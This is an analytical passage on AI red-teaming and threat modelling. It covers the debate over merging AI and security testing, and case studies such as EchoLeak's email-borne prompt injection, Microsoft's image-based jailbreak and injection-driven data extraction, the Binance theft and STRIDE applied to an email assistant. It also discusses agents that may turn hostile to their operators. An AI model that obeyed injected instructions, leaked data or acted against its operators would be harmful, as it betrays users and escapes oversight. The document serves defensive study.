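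Those who favour merging the two practices can reply that good cyber red teams already look beyond computers to the organisation. They also have partial support from Majumdar and colleagues, who advise AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity's decades of experience and say that security frameworks could organise and automate much of what is now called AI red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues caution, however, that these practices may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting.

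The reply covers the methods but not the first row of the table. According to Sinha and colleagues, one of the red team's duties in an exercise is to prioritise the goals of the host, the organisation under test. A team that has agreed to serve the council's goals is badly placed to say the council should change them.

On the other hand, the wider version of red-teaming has no obvious boundary. Its seven stages include rollback procedures, data protection and staff training, which most organisations already have people responsible for. Majumdar and colleagues give no example of a project that has gone through the whole process, so their paper doesn't show what it would cost or which problems it would find. A council could get most of the benefit by having an independent group challenge the plan at the start and a joint red team attack the system later. Whether the council calls the first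 group a red team seems unimportant, as long as that group can reject the plan.

### "Security theater" and what came after

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues wrote that treating AI red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk came close to security theatre, which is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. At the time, a US presidential order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should do it, what they should look for or what should happen to the results.

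Besides research papers, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises for which they could find public accounts: those for Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models in the DEF CON contest. Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the public accounts gave specific examples of the bad behaviour. In one exercise, testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce. They also noted that a company's own testers will probably never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it can't enforce it.

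That all the models were released is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies proposed or made changes after testing, and releasing an improved model can be a good decision. The main difficulty was that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the changes had worked. Feffer and colleagues also relied on what companies chose to publish. They still saw some value in red-teaming, which in each case had uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

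Some of this has since changed. The presidential order is no longer in force. The European Union's AI Act, which its member states adopted in May 2024, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they do. In the template and case studies in its account of red-teaming 100 products, Microsoft answered several of the questions that Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to answer, such as what a test was for and which user or attacker the testers had in mind.

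Three of the five people who wrote the "security theater" paper, Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari, also helped write the 2025 position paper in favour of merging. That move makes sense if the problem with AI red-teaming is that nobody has agreed on scope, reporting or responsibility for fixes, because cybersecurity already has rules of engagement that address this.

That answer deals with vagueness much better than with motive, because a company that wants a good result can agree in writing to an easy test and then run it impeccably. Cybersecurity has had this problem for a long time. Singh and colleagues cite accounts of organisations that took certain machines offline before a penetration test so that nobody would find the flaws in them. Merging the teams would bring in the security profession's paperwork along with its ways of getting round it, and the public would still need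 a way to learn what the testers had left out.

### Who chooses the harms

If a system's owner sets the scope of testing, the owner also decides whose harms are considered. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, think AI companies are repeating a mistake that social media companies made. Early platforms asked their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful, and the rule was often to remove whatever felt bad. These employees did not resemble the users and tended to underestimate the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI companies also began with their own employees, who are rarely rewarded for knowing about history, law or other cultures. The more than 50 outside experts OpenAI brought in to test GPT-4 came mainly from content safety and cybersecurity.

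This is an argument by analogy, and Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that they did no new empirical study for it. But there is some evidence that outsiders notice different things. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which began in July 2023, members of the public looked for innocent-sounding requests that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Singh and colleagues describe one request, for a picture of people eating certain foods, that produced racist stereotypes of Black people. No one had bypassed a safeguard, so a search for jailbreaks would have missed it, and a tester who didn't know the stereotype might have seen nothing wrong with the picture.

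Public testing has its own problems. Participants usually see a model only after the company has built it and made the important choices. Companies rarely tell hired testers what they changed as a result of the testing, and one tester told Singh and colleagues that he could not tell whether his findings had affected the content policy. A student who took part in the DEF CON contest suspected that the companies were taking part mainly to collect data.

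*Experimental Publics*, a later paper that quotes some of the same interviewees, helps explain the disappointment by distinguishing feedback that improves a product from feedback that lets the public hold its maker to account. A company can collect thousands of hostile prompts and use them to improve its filters without giving anyone outside the company a say. The paper also denies that there is a single public interest for testers to represent.

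In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Most observers blamed a hidden step that added diversity terms to users' requests. Google had introduced the step to correct a real bias, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not all show white men, but the result was absurd. People then argued about what the model should have done, and recruiting more testers would not have settled the argument.

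Sinha and colleagues would respond by bringing in outside experts, protecting researchers who act in good faith, and letting them publish after a delay. Those steps would help, especially the last, but the host would still define the scope, the priorities and the results it wanted. The same would be true of a separate AI red team, because its members would work for the same company and report to the same executives. The public-interest argument is a serious objection to letting companies choose all their own tests, but it has little bearing on whether AI red-teamers and security testers should work in the same team.

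### When the model may be the adversary

Some testers check whether a model is dangerous because it works well. In 2023 the RAND Corporation had people play attackers planning a large-scale biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and compared their plans. Anthropic calls its own tests of this sort "frontier threats red teaming". The attacker in these exercises is a user of the system, and the potential victims are people outside it. The tester is looking for an ability, which may not be a flaw in the usual sense, since the same knowledge of biology could help a medical student.

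Those who favour merging the two fields have a good reply, which is that such a test needs the realistic attacker that cybersecurity insists on. RAND's comparison was designed to measure how much a model adds to what that attacker could find online. Neither a cyber red team nor most AI testers could judge the plans alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that using one language model to grade another is unreliable in fields such as medicine and weapons, and they turned to specialists. They also skip some tests when a small model clearly lacks the relevant knowledge, but they list how to test for persuasion, deception and self-replication as an open question.

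Testing for unintended goals need not involve an outside attacker, because an AI agent may itself act against the company that runs it. Sinha and colleagues compare this to the insider threat, and the practical side of the comparison holds up well. A bank can limit the damage a dishonest employee could do without knowing what its employees are thinking. It gives each person only the access they need, requires two people for a large transfer, and keeps records that somebody checks. A company could restrict an agent in the same ways, and a cyber red team could test the restrictions by playing an agent that has turned hostile.

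The parallel is weaker for finding the culprit. Employers look for debts, grievances and sudden changes in behaviour, and they rely on most staff being afraid of prison. None of this has an obvious counterpart in a language model. A dishonest cashier is also usually an exception among honest colleagues, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same fault. However, testers can put the model through the same temptation a thousand times and wipe its memory after each, which a bank can't do with its staff.

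Testers therefore need to check both whether the safeguards would hold if the model were hostile and whether the model is in fact inclined to misbehave. Security specialists are well suited to the first job, but the second calls for people who study how models learn and how they behave when they detect no monitoring. Majumdar and colleagues, citing other research, say that most AI experts neglect insider risk, so the AI side would benefit from working with people who consider it.

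In September 2025 Sinha and colleagues judged that misaligned systems had so far posed very little risk, or had shown misalignment only in artificial settings, but they expected the problem to matter more as agents became more capable. Those who want red-teaming to be wider than security disagree about how much attention such risks deserve. Gillespie and colleagues object that many red-teaming efforts focus more on speculative threats to human existence than on harms that people already suffer. Both concerns fall outside ordinary security, and they compete for the same budget.

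### What the merged team would have to measure

Under most of these objections, a company could still combine its AI and security testers, but it would be dangerous to let the combined team judge itself only by security's usual standards. In the opinion piece *Security methods, safety goals*, Leal (2025), who runs automated attacks on AI products, warns that work labelled "security-only" tends to get security's scope, staff and measures. The team then overlooks biased treatment and manipulation of users, even if nobody decided that they were unimportant.

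Leal's example is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The new remit kept biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and dropped bias and other social harms. The government's use of "security" seems to cover a model that helps someone make a weapon but not one that treats job applicants unfairly.

Leal would keep security's methods and judge them by how much harm they prevent. In one of Leal's tests, of 24 models set up as company chatbots, direct prompt injection worked against every model, with success rates from the low single digits to well over 60 per cent. A manager cannot tell from those rates alone which chatbot to worry about. A chatbot that is compromised in half of attacks but can only answer questions about opening hours may be safer than one that is rarely compromised but can move money.

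Expected harm is much harder to count than successful attacks. A bank can estimate its losses from fraud, but it's less clear how to put a figure on slightly bad advice to a million lonely people, or weigh it against a single large theft. A manager who needs a number for a quarterly report will be tempted to go back to counting exploits, and the test with the grieving user would probably be among the first dropped. To prevent that, the company would have to write harms without an attacker into the scope of the exercise before it starts, and give someone outside the security department the authority to decide whether the results are acceptable.

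## Where AI systems are attacked: the model or the system around it

Once a company has decided which harms matter, its testers have to work out where an attacker could get in. An AI product has the same entry points as ordinary software, such as login pages and upload forms, plus any email, image or file that its model will process. When someone connects an assistant to a shared folder, a supplier's invoice in that folder becomes part of the attack surface, even though nobody has installed a new server.

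Treating AI as attack surface means listing the places where an outsider could influence the product, through content as well as network connections, and then tracing what that influence could reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers must assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. Under this assumption, testers gain little by arguing over whether an injection would succeed, and can go straight to examining how the product could harm its owner if one did.

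Changing the model can also enlarge the attack surface. Microsoft's team explains that larger models can often understand instructions in encodings such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits, while smaller models may not. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were also generally better at following users' instructions, which makes them more helpful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. So a company that upgrades its model may need to repeat its security tests, even if its own code hasn't changed.

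### The attack surface, layer by layer

| Layer | Entry point | What an attacker could gain | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and model files | Web pages that a training set draws on; model files from the internet | Hidden behaviour in the model; control of the computer that loads the file | Data scientists |
| Serving infrastructure | Upload services, network addresses, traffic to and from users | Other people's conversations; a way into internal servers | Cloud or platform engineers |
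| Prompts and retrieved content | Chat box, emails, shared files, web pages, images | Influence over what the model does with the user's data | Product team for the prompts, often nobody for the documents |
| Memory | Text that the product saved from an earlier session | Influence that outlasts the original message | Product team |
| Tools and credentials | Access tokens, results that tools return | Whatever the agent has permission to do | Whichever team connected the agent |
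| Outputs | Text that a browser, database or script acts on | Data sent to an outsider; code that runs on a company's machines | Owners of the receiving software |
| Third-party components | Outdated libraries, plug-ins, tampered updates | The same access as the component | An outside supplier, with the security team watching |

The last column describes a typical large company, and in a small one the same person may own every row. Some layers look familiar to security staff but belong to people who do not see security as their job. For example, some model file formats can carry code that runs when somebody loads the model, so a data scientist who tries out a free model may be running a stranger's program on a computer that holds customer records. A security engineer would probably refuse to run an unknown program there, but might never hear about the model.

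An agent's memory can delay the damage from an attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can save the effects of hostile input in its memory and act on them later. For example, a user might delete a malicious email on Monday, but the assistant might still act on a note about it the following week.

In the outputs layer, a model's text needs the same sanitizing as a visitor's comment on a public blog. Text influenced by a stranger's email, for example, deserves no more trust than the email. Developers can easily forget this because the text comes from inside their own product.

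Attackers who steal credentials can bypass the model. *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Sophos that criminals are targeting the access tokens, service credentials and developer tools that connect AI products to company systems. In August 2025, for instance, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams. Salesforce accepted the tokens, so the attackers could copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies without having to fool a chatbot.

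### AI as target, route and insider

An AI system can have different roles in an attack, and a company needs different defences for each. It is the *target* if the attacker wants part of the AI itself, such as the model's parameters or training data, or wants the model to give wrong answers. For example, a spam filter is the target when a spammer rewords messages until they get through.

An AI product is a *route* if an attacker uses a flaw in it to reach something elsewhere that it was never meant to give access to. The video tool in Microsoft's case study was a route into internal servers.

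An AI system is a *trusted insider* if it does damage using permissions that somebody deliberately gave it. An assistant that can read all of its user's email and also send messages needs no further access to leak the email. This is the confused deputy problem, and it makes the attack harder to notice. When someone uses a video tool as a route, the company's records may show a server making connections it should not have made, but when someone misuses an assistant, they may show only an authorised program opening files it was allowed to open.

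The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026) concludes in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (roughly, "Record theft of 8.4 trillion won: was AI used?") that a company that checks only who has logged in will miss this kind of misuse, so it must also check whether it has authorised what they are doing. This is much harder to automate than checking whether a login is valid, because whether an assistant should be sending a customer list to an outside address, for example, depends on why it is doing so.

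### Microsoft's security findings

A simple way to classify an attack is to imagine replacing the model and the software around it, one at a time. If the attack would still work on a model that never followed instructions from untrusted sources, the flaw is in the software. If it would still work with flawless software around the original model, the flaw is in the model. If either replacement alone would have stopped it, the attack combines flaws in both.

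The flaw in Microsoft's video tool was in its software, so a better model would have made no difference. The tool ran an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The testers' file made FFmpeg request internal resources on their behalf, and the application's response included details of those resources. This is server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a server to make requests that the outsider could not make directly.

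Another operation by the same team combined several weaknesses. The testers first wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data, which led the system to reveal the names of some of its internal Python functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. Finally, they ran the script and extracted private user data. The model had followed instructions it should have ignored, but it could not have leaked the data if its scripts had been unable to call those functions. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not name the product or explain what its software did to contain such scripts, so "combination" is a reasonable but uncertain classification.

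One of the team's jailbreaks exploited a weakness in the model itself. The model, which accepts both images and text, usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the team wrote the same kind of instruction on an image. Flawless software around the model would not have changed that, although a filter might have caught some of the results. Testers need to list every kind of input separately because a model's safeguards can work for one kind and fail for another.

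Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw that outside researchers, led by Roy Weiss, found in how AI assistants send their replies. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot sent each answer piece by piece as the model produced it. Encryption hid the words from anyone watching the network, but not the length of each piece. The researchers trained language models to guess the text from the sequence of lengths. They reconstructed about 29 per cent of responses accurately and identified the topic of about 55 per cent. This is alarming for someone asking a chatbot about an illness, even though the attack could not accurately reconstruct most responses.

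Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as an ordinary security risk because the attack exploited no weakness in the model, and only a more secure way of sending data could prevent it. They are right, but even a pure software flaw can take some AI knowledge to find. This leak existed because the products stream their answers in small pieces of text, and the attackers needed a language model to interpret the lengths of those pieces. A network tester who knew nothing about language models might not have thought to look for it.

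These cases support the view that a team should test the whole product, but they are less useful for deciding how to divide a budget between the model and the software around it. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, but it published only five detailed case studies, and only the one on the video tool concerns a conventional software flaw. The team reported how its work divided between safety and security testing, but not how many weaknesses were in models and how many were in the surrounding software.

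### EchoLeak and Moltbook

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and files. EchoLeak is probably the clearest public example of a flaw that involves both the model and the system around it.

An outsider would email an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as though they were for a person, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the hidden instructions, and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would send that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

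The attack required the model to follow an outsider's instructions and the software to let the model's answer trigger an external request. Microsoft had protections at the second stage too. Copilot was supposed to remove links to external sites, and the browser was supposed to load images only from approved sites. But Copilot missed links written in one particular format, and an approved Microsoft service could forward requests to other sites. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected.

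Separate model and browser teams might each have dismissed their half of the EchoLeak attack path as a minor fault. Aim Security's researchers traced the whole path, so EchoLeak is close to the kind of finding that advocates of joint testing predict. It does not show that a joint team inside Microsoft would have found the flaw sooner.

EchoLeak also poses a problem for ranking AI products by how independently they act. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of autonomy, from a single request and response, with minimal risk, to systems that plan, act and learn continuously, with very high risk. Its example for the middle level, rated "moderate" risk, is products that retrieve documents before answering. Copilot was working this way when EchoLeak could have exposed a company's files. The scale may be a fair guide to how hard a system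 is to predict and audit, but the possible damage depends at least as much on what the system can read and where its output goes. A highly autonomous agent on an isolated computer with no confidential data could pose much less risk.

A 2026 case began with a software flaw. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, had left its main database open to the public. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that they could read private messages and about 1.5 million access tokens, and could change other accounts' posts. The database lacked access rules, an ordinary mistake that web developers have made for decades. On this site, though, anyone who could edit a post could also put text in front of thousands of agents that might obey it. An attacker who did so would have combined a software attack with an attack on the models. A conventional penetration tester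 would have found the open database but could easily have underrated the flaw by treating the posts as mere text.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and used one of its internal AI tools during the theft. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) retell the report Binance published on November 3. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it.

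The attackers had been at work since June. An engineer on the team that runs the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he did and whom he worked with.

In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company arranged several interviews and then asked him to take a coding test. The engineer downloaded the test onto his work computer, and it installed malware that his security software didn't detect.

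On October 20 the attackers used this computer, together with the internal AI tool, to take over the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token that let its user deploy programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a program of their own, and ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent them 233.46 million units of the currency XRP, and the attackers moved on to other currencies. Binance said around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3.

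People quickly disagreed about how much AI had to do with the Binance breach. The strongest claim is in the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI write software without checking it closely, and nothing in Muncaster's sequence of events involves such code. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was making hacking much easier, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) interpreted as blaming AI for the breach. Lee, writing the day before Binance's report came out, acknowledged that nobody had confirmed any use of AI but thought it likely because the exchange was so well defended. That inference is weak, since attackers got past good defences long before language models existed.

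These three mostly concern attackers' use of AI rather than AI as attack surface. The attackers may well have had AI help. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean groups use AI to research targets and deceive them. Lee also recounts a case that Google published in September 2026, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. An attacker's AI makes the existing entry points to the victim's systems easier to attack, but it adds no new ones.

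Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, makes the distinction well in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the only new element was that the victim had AI and the attacker used it. The poisoned developer tool, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to deploy programs were all old methods, and he said "none of it required a model." Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so he has some reason to emphasise fake interviews, but his list matches Binance's account.

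He adds that this was the first large incident in which the public record raised the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as large. In August 2025, attackers put malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for building software, and the code instructed AI assistants already on developers' computers to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

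The hardest thing to establish is what the Binance tool actually did. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", and the published accounts agree only that the tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two others. At least three explanations fit:

- The attackers gave the tool hostile instructions, and its model carried them out. The AI would then have been at fault, along with whoever gave it such reach.
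- They used the tool as its designers intended, from an account that had too much access. Any remote administration program with the same access would have served them equally well.
- They altered the tool's software so that it delivered malware to other people who used it, which is an ordinary attack on a software supply chain.

Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and the controls on access to it, which is consistent with all three explanations. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that co-CEO Yi He said on November 28 that the company had loosened some employee permissions during its push to adopt AI and would tighten them again. It does not say whether the loosened permissions had anything to do with the theft. If they did, the second explanation would look the most likely, and the lesson would be more about permissions than about models.

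On the published facts, the theft is best classified as a conventional intrusion in which one step exploited the trust placed in an AI tool. That step was important because it took the attackers from a job-seeker's laptop to the people who ran the wallets. They had already spent months on the operation, so they might have found another way to reach those people without the tool. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether there was also an AI flaw.

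### Gaps in the public record

A handful of cases is too few to establish how often attackers target the model rather than the software around it. Companies have little reason to publicise a breach unless the law or their customers force them to. Binance could hardly have hidden the disappearance of $6.3 billion, but a company that lost a few contracts through its email assistant could stay quiet, and might not even know about the loss.

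Employees have reasons to stay quiet too. Segal points out that someone who runs malware during a job interview can report it only by admitting to their employer that they used a company laptop to look for another job. He says he has no information on whether this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report, which he says almost no company has done.

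Published evidence often comes from organisations with an interest in how it is presented. Microsoft chose its five case studies, Binance wrote the account of its own failure, and Aim Security gained publicity from EchoLeak. Sophos sells protection against the threats it describes. It quotes a 466.7 per cent rise in active AI agents within businesses over a year, a figure that comes from another security vendor, BeyondTrust, and is hard to interpret without the starting number.

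Research has a different bias, because red teams mostly find the kinds of weakness they look for. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and examined 22 in which researchers had carried out attacks and released code, prompts or data. The attacks concentrated on prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, mostly in single-agent systems. Researchers paid less attention to threats that unfold over a long period, pass between several agents, or exploit the relationship between an agent and its user. The Binance theft was fairly close to these less-studied threats, since it took five months and relied heavily on deceiving people.

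Baek and colleagues warn that their findings describe the studies they selected and do not prove gaps in the field as a whole. They excluded studies that released no materials, and a company that has broken into its own live product is unlikely to release any. They also excluded attacks that apply to any language model and are not specific to agents. Their count therefore does not show whether the model or the surrounding software is weaker, but it does suggest that the published tests omit much of what a patient attacker would try.

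### Inventory, ownership, permissions and logs

The cases don't show which layer is weakest, but a company can act without knowing. It should first make an inventory that lists, for each AI product, the model and its supplier, what the product can read, who can put text there, which tools and credentials it has, and what other software acts on its output. The entry for who can put text there is the one a conventional list of computers and programs would lack. With that entry, people could have spotted the risk in Copilot's access to email, since anyone can send an email.

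An inventory of AI agents goes out of date quickly. Palmer writes that employees have been deploying coding agents and assistants themselves, and that these agents commonly receive privileged access to core systems. A company that relies on an annual survey would miss many of them. It could instead require agents to be registered before they get an access token, so that unregistered agents can't connect to anything important. Some employees would no doubt give an agent their own password to get around this.

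Each entry also needs a named owner responsible for the whole path from input to damage. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. That division is sensible, but it works only if some product team accepts that the problem is theirs. A flaw like EchoLeak involves the people who run the filter, those who display the answers and those who maintain the list of approved sites. Without an owner, each group could reasonably wait for the others to fix it.

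Least privilege, the old security rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its job, can be applied without knowing how the next attack will work. After finding the flaw in the video tool, Microsoft updated the faulty component and moved it to an isolated environment where it could not reach the network, which limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. Lee would apply the same principle to assistants by requiring separate permissions for looking something up and changing it, and for drafting a message and sending it. He warns against relying on a written instruction telling the model to ignore outsiders' commands. The software itself should limit which data the assistant can open and where it can send anything.

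Sophos also recommends a manual check before an agent enters a new area. But an agent may ask for approval so often that the reviewer starts clicking "yes" without reading, and the check then adds delay but little protection. Manual checks are probably best kept for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as moving money or deploying new software. If Binance had required a second person to approve any new program that could reach its signing service, the stolen token might not have been enough.

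This kind of restriction makes an assistant less useful, because it can't answer most questions without access to most files. That is presumably why Binance loosened permissions in the first place. Security teams that ignore this will fail to persuade whoever wants the product, so they need to be able to say which particular permission is dangerous and what would make it safe.

Lee also wants companies to prepare for the restrictions to fail. They should have a way to disconnect an agent at once, and contracts that specify how soon an outside AI supplier must report an incident and what records it must hand over. He notes that using a famous supplier's model does not excuse a company from its own duties under South Korea's data protection law. He recommends logging what the AI read, which functions it ran, and who approved any important action. Companies should limit what they keep and who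 can see it, because a full record of an assistant's work contains personal data and trade secrets.

The first item on that list is easy to leave out, but without it an attack is harder to investigate. After an attack like EchoLeak, an ordinary access log would show an employee's assistant opening files the employee was entitled to open. To find the cause, an investigator would have to know that a stranger's email was in the model's input at the same time.

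## Whether one threat model can cover software and AI weaknesses

Once a team knows what an AI product can read, who can add text to those sources and which tools the product can use, it can start working out what might go wrong. Security teams have standard methods for doing this with ordinary software, and researchers have extended them to AI, usually by adding entries to a checklist. A hybrid threat model has to cover software weaknesses, AI weaknesses and attack paths that combine the two, and it isn't obvious that a longer checklist covers all three.

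The methods are easiest to compare using a hypothetical assistant that reads an employee's incoming email, searches the company's files and can send email.

### STRIDE and a drawing of the assistant

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft, is one of the most widely used threat-modelling methods. It is a checklist of six threats, each of which violates a different security property.

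| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone logs in as the employee |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a message in the mailbox |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone deletes the record of a message that the assistant sent |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A stranger reads the company's files |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of mail stops the assistant from working |
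| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary employee gains an administrator's access |

Analysts first draw a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Then, for each element, they consider the threats that apply to its kind. A process can face all six types of threat, for example, while the main worries for a data store are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

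In a diagram of the assistant, the outside parties are the employee, anyone who writes to the employee, and anyone who receives mail from the assistant. The processes are the mail server, the language model, the search tool, the sending tool, and a controlling program that connects them. The data stores are the mailbox, the company's files, and a log.

A stranger's email reaches the mailbox through the mail server. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the controlling program copies the messages into the model's input, along with the request and the developer's standing instructions. If the model's output names the search tool, the program runs the search and adds the results to the input. If the output names the sending tool, the program passes that tool an address and text, and the message leaves through the mail server.

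These flows cross four trust boundaries, and each has threats of both kinds:

| Trust boundary | Software threats | AI threats |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox: mail arrives from the internet | Forged sender, infected attachment, flood of messages | Text written for the model to obey, perhaps where the employee won't see it |
| Input: messages and files reach the model | A bug that mixes in another employee's mail | The model treats a message as an instruction, or a search finds a file that someone planted |
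| Tools: the model's output becomes an action | A stolen access token, or a search account that can open too many folders | The model uses a tool on a stranger's behalf, or picks the wrong recipient by mistake |
| Exit: mail leaves the company | A bad forwarding rule, or a tool that accepts any address | The model puts confidential text in an innocent-looking reply |

An analyst used to ordinary software could easily leave out the input boundary, because the company owns both the mailbox and the assistant. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* warns developers against a similar mistake with training data, telling them to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and its supplier, and to include the data stores and the machines that host them in the threat model. A mailbox deserves the same suspicion, because strangers write much of what the company stores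 in it.

Now suppose a stranger's message tells the assistant to find the company's draft contracts and forward them. The employee asks for a summary, the message enters the model's input, and the model requests a search. The search tool logs in with a shared account that can open every folder, including a legal folder the employee can't open. The search returns the contracts, the model requests that they be sent to the stranger, and the sending tool accepts the address because it accepts any address.

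STRIDE can describe each step of this attack. The stranger's text passes for the employee's request, which is a kind of spoofing. The search opens files the employee has no right to see, which is elevation of privilege, and the contracts leave the company, which is information disclosure. But an analyst who examines the diagram one element at a time may list these as three separate entries, and readers of the list would not know that they form one attack.

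Baek and colleagues make a more general version of this complaint, arguing that classifying threats by a single feature, such as the component under attack, can obscure the path of compromise. Their scheme records the part affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the type of agent on which researchers have tested the attack. This helps find gaps in the research, but they acknowledge that it does not record the order of events. For the assistant, it would still not show that the search has to come before the sending.

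STRIDE also has problems on ordinary software, and a team that extends it to AI inherits them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation that found the method fairly slow and likely to miss threats. It cites another in which written descriptions were sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether a list of threats was complete.

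### Two hundred malicious messages

A model's input boundary is less predictable than a password check, which rejects the same wrong password every time. The model may act on a hostile message after ignoring a similar one, so analysts need to consider how many attempts an attacker can make.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker sends 200 malicious messages and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting the contracts out. A real team would have to estimate this rate from repeated trials. The attacker needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate. Here that is 1 − 0.95^200, or about 99.996 per cent, and the expected number of successes is around ten.

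The company then installs a filter that stops 90 per cent of the messages that would have succeeded. The success rate per message falls to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in 200 messages falls to 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. This is a real improvement, but an attacker who sends 2,000 messages is again almost certain to succeed at least once. Sending more email costs very little, though 2,000 unusual messages might attract attention.

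If the company instead removes the assistant's ability to send mail outside the company, the chance of success by this path is zero, however many messages arrive and however easily the model is fooled. This only works if the sending tool enforces the rule, because an instruction to the model is not enough. Other paths may also remain open. The assistant might still send the contracts to a colleague whose account the attacker controls, or leak them through a web address, as Copilot could in the EchoLeak case.

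The 63 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that messages succeed or fail independently, so it is not a forecast. If the attacker sent 200 copies of one message and the model treated them all alike, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of success would stay at 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent with the filter. Varied messages are closer to independent, and an attacker who can see which ones fail may do better than the formula suggests. The advantage of removing the permission doesn't depend on independence or the success rate, so the company can work it out before testing the model.

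### Two frameworks called STRIDE-AI

Researchers have used the name STRIDE-AI for at least two different methods. Mauri and Damiani published the older one in *STRIDE-AI* in 2021, before products built on language models were common. It focuses on the data developers use and produce while building a model, such as raw data, labelled examples and test cases. For each asset, analysts work out how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and therefore which of the six threats applies.

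Developers use validation data, for instance, to decide when a model has learned enough. Altering even one item may make the error rate appear to rise and end training too soon, so analysts would list tampering as a threat to this data. Mauri and Damiani try the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company.

They also redefine the six properties for machine learning. Confidentiality means that someone observing the model should learn no more about a training record than if a random record had replaced it. Authorisation means that only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs. The email assistant fails to meet this definition even without an attack, because any stranger with the employee's address can put text in the model's input. The definition dates from when models took their inputs mostly from sensors and company databases,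 but it identifies the assistant's main problem better than some newer lists do.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, give each of the six threats an AI version. Spoofing becomes impersonation of a trusted model, tampering becomes poisoning, and repudiation becomes the loss of records that would trace an output to its source. Information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through queries, and denial of service becomes the exhaustion of expensive computing resources. Elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting round the model's safety training. Analysts apply this in four steps:

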